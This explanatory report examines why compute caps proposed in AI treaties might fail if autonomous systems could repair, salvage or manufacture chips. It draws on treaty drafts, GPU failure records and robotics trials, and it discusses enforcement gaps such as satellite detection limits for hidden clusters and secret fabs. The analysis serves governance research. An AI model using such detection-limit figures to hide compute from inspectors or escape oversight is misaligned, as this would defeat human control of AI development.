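# Why hardware compute caps fail once an autonomous system can fabricate or repair itself

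## What is a hardware compute cap, and what does it take for granted?

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on how much computing hardware anyone may hold for artificial intelligence (AI), or on how much calculation anyone may do with it. Most proponents fear that AI far more capable than humans would escape human control, and they want governments, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from training it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, defines the cap as a ban on developing AI systems above a set level of compute. No country has adopted one. The idea still looks more practical than most plans for controlling software, because the chips that train advanced AI come from a handful of factories that inspectors could watch. Machines that could repair, salvage or manufacture such chips without people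 would weaken that advantage, though how much is mostly an engineering question.

### Units of compute

"Compute" means both the hardware and the amount of calculation, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) uses it in both senses. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run, the long calculation that sets a model's internal values from data, is measured in total FLOP. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

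An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, and its computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) at 16-bit precision. The paper is the most detailed draft treaty so far and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

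A limit on hardware can serve as a limit on computation because the time a run takes is its total number of operations divided by the hardware's speed. Scher and colleagues consider sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision, which is twice as fast as 16-bit, and assume that half of the theoretical speed goes to useful work. That gives about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes two years. Someone with sixteen chips could in principle do the larger run, but few projects would wait that long.

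### Why the rules aim at chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard case for regulating chips. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable because governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer, and quantifiable because anyone with the right records can count operations. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to detect, withhold or measure. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that software costs almost nothing to copy and easily crosses borders, while large amounts of compute are, like enriched uranium, scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

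The weak point of a compute cap is that FLOP measure danger only indirectly. As Aguirre acknowledges in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of three each year at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. After three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once required 2.7 × 10^25. Their draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as hardware, including research on better AI chips and better ways to fabricate them.

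### What the law says in late 2026

The best-known compute number in force is a reporting threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. A company that does so may train at ten or a hundred times the threshold, so the Act does not cap compute. The United States had a reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule covered large training runs, as well as cloud providers with clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. Ansari points out that these rules rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and that no jurisdiction has built an independent technical way to check them.

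The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among recent and pending state laws, alongside a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put safety and disclosure duties on developers of large models but do not limit how much hardware a developer may own.

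Export controls restrict who can buy hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it issued further restrictions a year later. The controls also cover chip-making equipment, but they don't limit how many chips a permitted customer can buy. The controls themselves also provide no way to verify where a chip ends up after the sale, or to stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent machines in the cloud.

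A true cap would bind everyone, including permitted customers, and none is in force in late 2026. The closest American bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. It would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centres. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it for AI at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the power used by 20,000 H100s, and has either very dense power supply or liquid cooling. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. It does not define "upgrading", which leaves open whether an operator could replace a failed accelerator with a newer one.

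The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has had more attention but has less to do with hardware. Senator Sanders's office announced it on 3 September 2026, with Representative Greg Casar as his partner in the House. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), reported then that the full text was not yet out and that support was unclear. The bill has not become law. According to the official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. The summary gives no FLOP figure or chip limit, so the agency would have to work out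 how to recognise a forbidden system before it was finished.

### The proposed caps

Treaty proposals give the numerical thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" made of chip registries, production quotas and limits built into hardware. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) calls for measures strong enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds from these and other plans, and its figures for *A Narrow Path* are the ones used below.

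| Proposal | Limit on total calculation | Limit on speed | Lower tier: monitoring, licensing or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per training run; 10^23 for further training of existing models | None | From 10^22 FLOP, and for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (given as an example) | 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster (given as an example) | None specified |
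| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | From 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP behind any model output | 10^20 FLOP/s for a running model | From 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a strict prohibition at 10^25 FLOP to Al Ramiah and colleagues, but the original wording is softer. The latter write that regulatory proposals "often cite" such a figure as an initial ceiling and that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny", so the figure reads more like an illustration than a commitment.

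The strictest and loosest ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand and apply to different things. Aguirre counts all the compute that goes into a model's output, and also limits a finished model's running speed to that of about 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues limit training to slightly less compute than DeepSeek-V3 used, which was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that ceiling by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

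The need for enforcement, however, favors higher thresholds. In the comments on MIRI's post explaining its thresholds, one contributor thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, which is about 27 hours of computation on a single H100. The contributor argued that nobody could police a limit that low, so a workable plan can't depend on one. The numbers in the table are based partly on guesses about what is dangerous and partly on what inspectors could manage.

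In practice, a "hardware cap" means a small allowance of unmonitored chips, plus supervision of all the rest. None of the four caps simply limits how many chips may exist. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country may keep large stocks of accelerators as long as any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) is in a declared facility open to inspection. The treaty's governing council could also limit the world's annual chip production. Broken and surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission.

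### The supply chain behind the caps

Supervision on that scale is conceivable because so few firms can make the hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in accelerators. Most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC process node, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support it. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. The memory, a fast stacked type called high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

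Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore follow nearly every new accelerator from the factory to the data centre. If tracking failed at a plant, governments could order it to stop production. The main exception is China, whose domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated manufacturing allows this kind of control is getting shorter.

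### What enforcement has to do

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, stopping anyone from acquiring unmonitored chips, and finding hardware that is already hidden.

They are fairly confident about monitored chips. Inspectors and cameras can watch a declared facility, and instruments can measure its power use and network traffic. Safeguards on the chips themselves may one day take over some of this work. If doubts remain, someone can cut the power to the whole building. They are also fairly confident about controlling the acquisition of chips through the supply chain. Regulators track each new chip, refuse transfers outside the system by default, and halt production at any fab (a chip factory) that they cannot track.

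Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail where hardware is hidden. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One satellite-image classifier they examined found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 the installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Ownership records help only partly. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would stay unaccounted for after a more thorough search. If owners are actively hiding chips, clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

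The draft treaty's allowance is 16 chips, and the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger than the smallest one owners must declare. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult, and they would rely on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers.

The scheme can survive this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if no new chips reach unmonitored owners, the search for hidden hardware is needed only once, when the agreement begins. Whatever the searchers miss is then a fixed stock of ageing machines, and AI chips typically last only a few years.

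All of this assumes that new chips come only from known factories, which people run and inspectors can enter. The search for hidden hardware relies on production records to put an upper bound on how much could be missing, and those records cover only known factories. Controls on acquisition have the same limit, because regulators can only track chips from fabs they know about. Even at declared facilities, an inspector who counts the chips in a building, or cuts their power, has to know that no others are being made or rebuilt elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the assumption holds today because the plant needed to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret. They expect it to hold for the coming years, but to weaken as violations require less hardware.

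## How would repair or manufacture by the machine itself defeat a cap?

Inspectors who watch every known chip factory can still miss chips that come from somewhere else. The argument that autonomous machines would defeat a compute cap builds on that gap, and it needs five premises:

1. A cap works only if regulators control the chips that already exist and every source of new ones.
2. They get that control through people and firms that a violator can't do without: chip makers, repairers, parts suppliers, and staff who might talk.
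3. An autonomous system could repair, salvage or manufacture computing hardware without those people and firms.
4. It could do so where inspectors could not find it or stop it.
5. The hardware it kept or gained would be enough to do what the cap forbids.

If all five hold, the cap no longer limits that system. The first two describe how the proposed treaties would work today. The third is an engineering forecast, and the fifth depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. The fourth is easy to overlook, but it matters because a robot that repairs accelerators inside a declared data centre, where inspectors count the chips and can cut the power, would not weaken the cap.

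### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

The premises come from several debates, most of them about human extinction rather than treaties. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, gave the third premise its fullest form in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). She wanted a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", so she proposed self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with their machines and industry, could keep running and multiplying if all humans were gone. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, discusses what that would take, from keeping power plants running to mining quartz and etching it into chips.

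Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He doubts that robots will soon be durable enough, since an economy can't run on machines that go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI will get good enough to relearn it by trial and error.

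A machine could violate a cap without being fully self-sufficient, though. It could make chips in secret and still buy electricity, robots and quartz from people. Cotra herself expects weaker milestones, such as how many humans a given population of AIs still depends on, to matter more for policy.

The fourth premise gets little support even from people who accept the third. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes robots building robots in a country that an AI already controls, and guesses this could take about a year. It names chip fabs as the main difficulty. It also concedes that conventional robotic industry would be visible and open to attack before it was finished.

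A thought experiment about salvage in forum debates supposes that every human has died and one human-level AI remains, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each chip the robots scavenge can run another copy of the AI. Sceptics object that power grids would collapse within days or weeks, which is true but wouldn't affect a machine with its own solar panel. Rebuilding a chip industry from there would still be slow. The scenario is about whether such a machine could keep going, and with no inspectors in it, it leaves open whether the machine could do so under a treaty.

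### A model of the chip stock

Repair, salvage and manufacture do different things to a stock of chips, and a one-line model keeps them apart. Let C(t) be the number of working chips in year t. Then:

C(t+1) = C(t)[1 − d(1 − q)] + s + f

Here d is the share of chips that fail in a year, q is the share of those failures that the system repairs, s is the number of chips it salvages in a year, and f is the number it makes in a year. The figures below are illustrative, and d is 10 percent in the first three rows.

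| Starting stock | What the system can do | Working chips after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Nothing | about 3,490 |
| 10,000 | Repair 80% of failures | about 8,170 |
| 10,000 | Repair 80% of failures and salvage 200 chips a year | 10,000 |
| 100 | Double its stock every year, after failures | 102,400 |

Repair cuts the yearly loss of chips from 10 percent of the stock to 2 percent, which leaves more than twice as many running after a decade. But repair alone can never raise the stock above the 10,000 chips the owner started with.

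Salvage can increase the stock, but only up to a limit. If s and f stay constant, the stock settles where yearly additions equal yearly losses, at (s + f) / [d(1 − q)]. Salvaging 200 chips a year will support a permanent stock of 2,000 without repair, or 10,000 with it. A factory that makes a constant 1,000 chips a year also reaches a limit, at 10,000 chips without repair and 50,000 with it.

The ceiling disappears only if f grows along with the stock, as it would if the factory could build more factories. A system that starts with 100 H100-equivalents and doubles every year reaches 10,000 in about 6.6 years, because a hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings. If it doubles every three years, it needs about 20 years. These doubling times are assumptions, and the estimates depend almost entirely on them.

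The model's assumptions favor the machine. The model treats d and q as constant, but both would change as old parts fail more often and spares run short. It also leaves out the power, cooling and networking that chips need. If the machine makes a chip with a hundredth of an H100's speed, that chip adds only 0.01 to a count in H100-equivalents.

### What each ability does to enforcement

Repair and manufacture damage different parts of the enforcement scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Repair mostly undermines the search for hidden hardware. Their scheme needs only one search, at the start of an agreement, if no new chips can reach hidden owners afterwards. But an owner with enough chips that the search missed could still break the rules for as long as those chips kept working. At the illustrative annual failure rate of 10 percent, half of a hidden stock fails in about six and a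 half years. If its owner repairs four failures in five, losing half the stock takes about 34 years, longer than the 20-year halt that *A Narrow Path* asks for.

Salvage weakens control over acquisition because it draws on hardware outside the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators and leave open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could produce a violation. If they could, a machine that was good at stripping and combining them would have a supply that no registry tracks. The draft treaty closes part of this gap by counting broken accelerators until inspectors certify their destruction, but that rule would be much harder to apply to every discarded gaming computer. Still, the pool of old machines is finite and grows only as fast as people make new ones.

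Manufacture would weaken a cap more than repair would. Regulators can't halt a fab they don't know about, and its chips wouldn't appear in the production records used to estimate the maximum number that could be hidden. Inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the treaty lasted.

None of these abilities does much to free chips in a declared facility. Inspectors can still count them and turn them off.

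### Would a working cap prevent the machine?

An obvious objection is that governments would adopt a cap precisely to stop anyone from building AI that could run a chip industry by itself. The machine in the third premise could therefore exist only if the cap had already failed, and the secret factory would be a later result of that failure.

This is a good answer if a strict worldwide cap is in force and a self-sufficient AI appears anyway, but a poor one if the AI arrives some other way, most likely before any cap exists. No cap is in force now, and if Cotra's forecast is right, governments have perhaps a decade to agree on one. A treaty signed after that would have to deal with systems that already existed. Scher and colleagues limit the further training of existing models, so they evidently expect some of those models to stay in use.

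The machine might also need less compute than the cap allows. Some proposals permit training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, and nobody has shown that a repair workshop needs a model trained with anywhere near that much compute. Lee points out that for most factory tasks a simple, specialised robot is already cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, as long as a person is there to handle the exceptions. Such narrow machines might keep a stock of chips running. But Cotra thinks that mining, building power plants and maintaining the robots themselves would take general-purpose robotics, which is closer to what a cap is supposed to prevent. A cap is therefore more likely to prevent manufacture than repair.

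Ordinary industry could also build most of the machine without intending to evade a treaty. Cotra expects strong commercial pressure to automate fabs, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee is less sure. He assumes that fabs have already automated most of their routine work, and that people remain because machines break down and only someone with very specific knowledge can fix them. If he is right, the work left to automate is largely repair. A compute cap doesn't restrict research on automating repair unless that research uses very large models.

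Some plans for controlling compute would even encourage such industry. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, recommends a deal called Plan A, under which the United States and China jointly supervise nearly all AI chips. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two countries later deploy AIs as capable as top human geniuses, and AI-assisted industry grows extremely fast inside special economic zones that all parties monitor. The machines in the third premise could then exist legally, and the arrangement's safety would depend on keeping them inside the zones.

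A state outside the agreement could certainly build chips, but it could do so with human engineers, in which case the cap's failure would have nothing to do with autonomy. Autonomous machines would change the outcome only for a state, or a smaller group, that lacked skilled people.

### Would a cap fail sooner for other reasons?

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a forbidden cluster can get before each enforcement task becomes impossible. They expect the search for hidden hardware to fail first as clusters shrink. Detection gets sharply worse below the satellite limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, partly because there are so many candidates. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the draw of about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary commercial customers also use electricity on the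 0.1-megawatt scale.

The paper treats the 10,000 figure with caution because it rests on a single open-research analysis. That analysis shows that sites of that scale can be detected, but it doesn't show that smaller ones can't be. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, while deliberate concealment would make detection harder by a very uncertain amount. The paper doesn't cover what governments would do after detecting a site.

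They apply similar reasoning to secret chip factories, which they consider infeasible today. As the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, a smaller and simpler factory would suffice, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied. By that reasoning, an enforcer who can't find the cluster has already failed, whether or not they could find the factory. This holds for a single violation but less well for a factory that keeps producing, because hidden clusters can't grow beyond their initial stock of chips without a supplier.

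Algorithmic progress is the other rival explanation, and the case for it got stronger in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he credits rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

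His colleague Sam McCandlish thinks a regulatory threshold of 10^26 by itself can miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The two proposed treaty ceilings are higher, at 10^27.

The disclosure is worrying because a cluster near the limit of reliable satellite detection could match the size of those runs in under eight months, provided its owner also had Anthropic's algorithms and data. Such a cluster, with 10,000 H100s running at half their theoretical 16-bit speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 234 days.

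On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news "really bad" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" of the Claude models need not include the largest. He supposes one of the strongest might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods would reduce this to about 10^26. If dangerous abilities appear only at that level or above, a cap could still restrict them.

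Plan A has the same weakness. Alexander reports that its designers expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, more than the roughly 95 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten's guess implies. The designers calculate that a state using only the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But Alexander writes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no deal between countries that distrust each other can hold, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

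Repair has a smaller effect than better algorithms. In the stock model, ten years of repair leaves the owner with 2.3 times as many chips as they would otherwise have. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and at that rate better algorithms deliver the same advantage in about nine months. Efficiency also grows faster than the chip stock of a factory that doubles it every year. The two effects multiply, so together they would make the system's useful compute grow sixfold a year.

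A small hidden group probably couldn't keep up that rate by itself, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Under that model, a group with as much research labour as a leading lab but a hundredth of its research compute would advance at about an eighth of the lab's pace. Tadepalli takes this as a reason to regulate research compute as well.

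Borrowed algorithms might not help a small cluster much either. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help much only in large training runs. His hypothetical technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. He doubts that this would slow the leading companies much, but a hidden cluster would be training at the smaller scales, where such techniques help least. One commenter on *AI 2040* guesses that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way. Another fears that researchers will find and publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough. A cap on large clusters would then fail without any repair or manufacture by the machine.

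If that doesn't happen, a cap could last long enough for machine manufacture to become important. In the same discussion, a participant suggests that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even as algorithms kept improving. Over 20 years, a system that began with 100 H100-equivalents and doubled its compute only once every three years would pass 10,000. Over the same period, a hidden stock maintained only by repair would shrink by a third, even if four in five failures were repaired.

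## How long can repair and salvage keep a fixed stock of chips running?

The stock model used an assumed annual failure rate of 10%. Operators of large clusters have published enough failure records to test that figure, and it looks too high for chips in a cool, well-run data centre, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

### What breaks in an AI server

Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A typical AI server holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors and memory, solid-state drives, power supplies, network cables, and fans or pumps. Fans and pumps wear out because they move. Power supplies age in the heat, and connectors can loosen as they warm and cool. Inside the GPU, circuits and memory cells slowly degrade.

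*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists everything that interrupted a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 23 percent of the interruptions, and faulty GPU circuits caused 7 percent. Drives, network equipment, ordinary memory and cooling together caused only about 10 percent. Devices on the server's internal data connection, including drives and GPUs, caused another 18 percent.

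Many of these faults need no repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, cites two studies of how often a restart on the same hardware is enough. A restart was enough for 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and for 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. These figures differ so much that the number of interruptions is a poor guide to the number of dead chips.

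A technician with spares can quickly replace ordinary parts such as drives, cables, fans and power supplies. The technician can swap a whole GPU too, but that uses up another chip from the stock. Repairing a circuit board is harder. If a power component or connection on the board fails, the chip may still work but can't be used until a skilled repairer fixes the board or moves the chip to another board.

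A workshop cannot repair a fault inside a chip, but the chip can sometimes work around it. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues explain in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) that recent Nvidia GPUs replace a faulty row of memory with a spare row. When the spares in that part of the memory run out, the repair fails, and engineers at the supercomputer the team studied replace any GPU that repeatedly reports this failure. The high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor, so when the memory wears out, both are usually lost.

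Some damaged circuits produce wrong results without raising any error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and warns that heavy training loads can expose defects that factory tests missed. Meta traced 37 interruptions from such errors to seven servers, and its engineers took several hours to several days to find each cause. An autonomous system would have to diagnose these faults as well as make the physical repairs.

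### How often accelerators fail

The best-known failure data come from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s. In 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and GPU memory caused 72, according to the breakdown reproduced in Lockwood's technical notes on large computer systems. That rate is about nine interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs, close to the illustrative 10 percent.

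Meta's newer job was interrupted less often, at 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, there were about three faults a year in the GPUs' own circuits and memory for every 100 GPUs, or five if every fault on the internal data connection is included. Both Meta figures overstate how often chips fail permanently, because some of those GPUs were returned to service.

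The longest public record of more serious faults comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses the first failure of each of its 19,319 GPUs. That failure was an uncorrectable memory error in 3,093 GPUs and a loss of contact with the host computer in 1,127. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these as the two main faults that could lead to a GPU's replacement. Together they affected 22 percent of the GPUs, or about 3.5 percent a year if every GPU served for seven years. The true rate was somewhat higher, since some GPUs served for less time. Titan's chips are also several generations old, and *Leto* cites a finding that H100s have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100s.

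Other reports give higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. The analyst Dylan Patel put returns of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, at 10 to 15 percent in the first two weeks (interview summarised in TBPN Digest, 2026). Such early failures matter less for a hidden stock that has already been running for a year. Industry sources in China told Reuters that a GPU there generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, which implies that 20 to 50 percent fail each year. Some of those chips have been running around the clock for years.

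The table shows the effect of these rates on a stock of 10,000 chips, again assuming that a good repairer fixes four failures in five.

| Basis for the rate | Share failing each year | Left after ten years without repair | Left after ten years with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious faults on Titan | 3.5% | about 7,000 | about 9,320 |
| GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run | 9% | about 3,890 | about 8,340 |
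| Repair needed every five years | 20% | about 1,070 | about 6,650 |
| Repair needed every two years | 50% | about 10 | about 3,490 |

Repair helps much more when chips fail often than when they rarely fail. At the 3.5 percent annual failure rate in the first row, an unrepaired stock takes more than 19 years to halve, which is a problem for enforcement plans that expect hidden chips to fail within a few years. Chips in a secret installation might fail faster if its cooling were poor, as GPUs in the hotter upper part of Titan's cabinets failed sooner than those at the bottom.

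None of these records covers ten years, and older chips may start to fail faster. Claims about total service life conflict. Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate of one to three years. The blogger Goedecke collects examples of longer service, including Google AI chips still fully in use after eight years and an academic cluster that lost fewer than 20 percent of its GPUs in six. He also notes that the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. The academic example comes from an online comment, and the Google example doesn't show how many chips failed. Even so, these examples are hard to reconcile with a life of one to three years.

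Much of the public argument about how long chips last is about money. Cloud companies used to assume that chips and servers would last about six years, according to AFP (2025), and investors now worry that chips will be obsolete sooner. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre short of electricity may replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same power. Under a cap, a hidden owner couldn't buy the newer chip and would have a strong reason to keep the old one running.

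### The repair trade in China

Workshops in China already extend the life of restricted chips. American export controls mean Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace A100s and H100s there, so around a dozen small companies repair them, according to the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). One firm in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and tests the chips in a room that can hold 256 servers. A second firm repairs up to 200 a month for about a tenth of the chip's original price.

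Those two firms together could handle 8,400 chips a year. TechRadar suggests that the whole trade might repair tens of thousands, but it assumes the other firms are similar to the largest. The firms told Reuters their volumes and prices but gave no success rate, so the 80 percent in the table is still a guess.

GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent shops that take working chips from dead circuit boards and rebuild them into cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. A processor can therefore stay in use after its original board fails. Salvage would be harder if chips disabled themselves when opened.

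The repair workshops' orders show that a violator can do without the manufacturer, although an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Skilled people still do the repairs, however, and a determined government could easily find a dozen firms that advertise on social media. An autonomous repairer would be valuable to a violator mainly because it could replace those firms.

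### What data-centre robots do alone

Today's robots are a long way from replacing a repair workshop. The jobs they do alone in data centres are mostly transport and monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that four-legged robots patrol sites and send video. tbreak describes a self-driving tug that moves heavy server racks for Meta, and a wheeled robot that tracks the company's inventory but can't tell a red warning light from a green one.

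Meta is also testing robots on real maintenance. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), drawing on WIRED's reporting, describes two-armed robots that have practised swapping network cables in Iowa since June 2025. Another arm turns servers off and on, and machines in Ohio remove and reinsert components. The cabling robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet manage the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

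Software for handling failures is much further ahead. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test Meta's diagnostic tool, which identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Meta's automation also removes faulty servers from a job, and spare GPUs can take over. A cluster can therefore run for a while with nobody in the building, as long as its owner accepts that failed machines won't be repaired.

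Failures of cheap parts would then put more GPUs out of use than failures of the GPUs themselves. At the rate in Meta's job, faults in drives, network equipment, ordinary memory and cooling would affect about nine servers in every 100 each year. If none cleared by itself, each could put eight working GPUs out of use. A robot that could only swap cables and drives would prevent most of that loss, and Meta's trials cover roughly that work.

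Such a robot would add little capacity to a small hidden cluster, though. A thousand GPUs fill about 125 servers, which at Meta's rate would have two interruptions a week, few enough that one part-time technician could handle them. The benefit to the owner would be having one fewer person who might talk to an inspector.

AWS has started using robots to process old data-centre equipment for reuse, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) credits this work with adding one to two years to the hardware's useful life. AWS is a large company, though, and can supply people, spare parts and replacement robots.

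### Robots that replace their own parts

A system without people would have to maintain its repair robots as well as its chips. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University give the closest laboratory demonstration in *Robot metabolism* (2025). They use the term for robots that grow or repair themselves using only energy and parts from other robots, without outside machinery.

Their building block is the Truss Link, a bar-shaped robot that weighs 280 grams and stretches from 28 to 43 centimetres. It contains two motors, batteries and a small controller with WiFi, and has a magnetic connector at each end. The materials cost more than $200. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards.

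The main experiment used seven links on a carpeted track almost four metres long. Three links joined into a triangle and another three into a star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the combined robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. It then picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

The stick made the robot 66.5 percent faster down a 10-degree slope. Its steps were on average about a quarter shorter, but it took one every 16 seconds instead of every 36. It also tended to veer off its path, and its speed varied far more.

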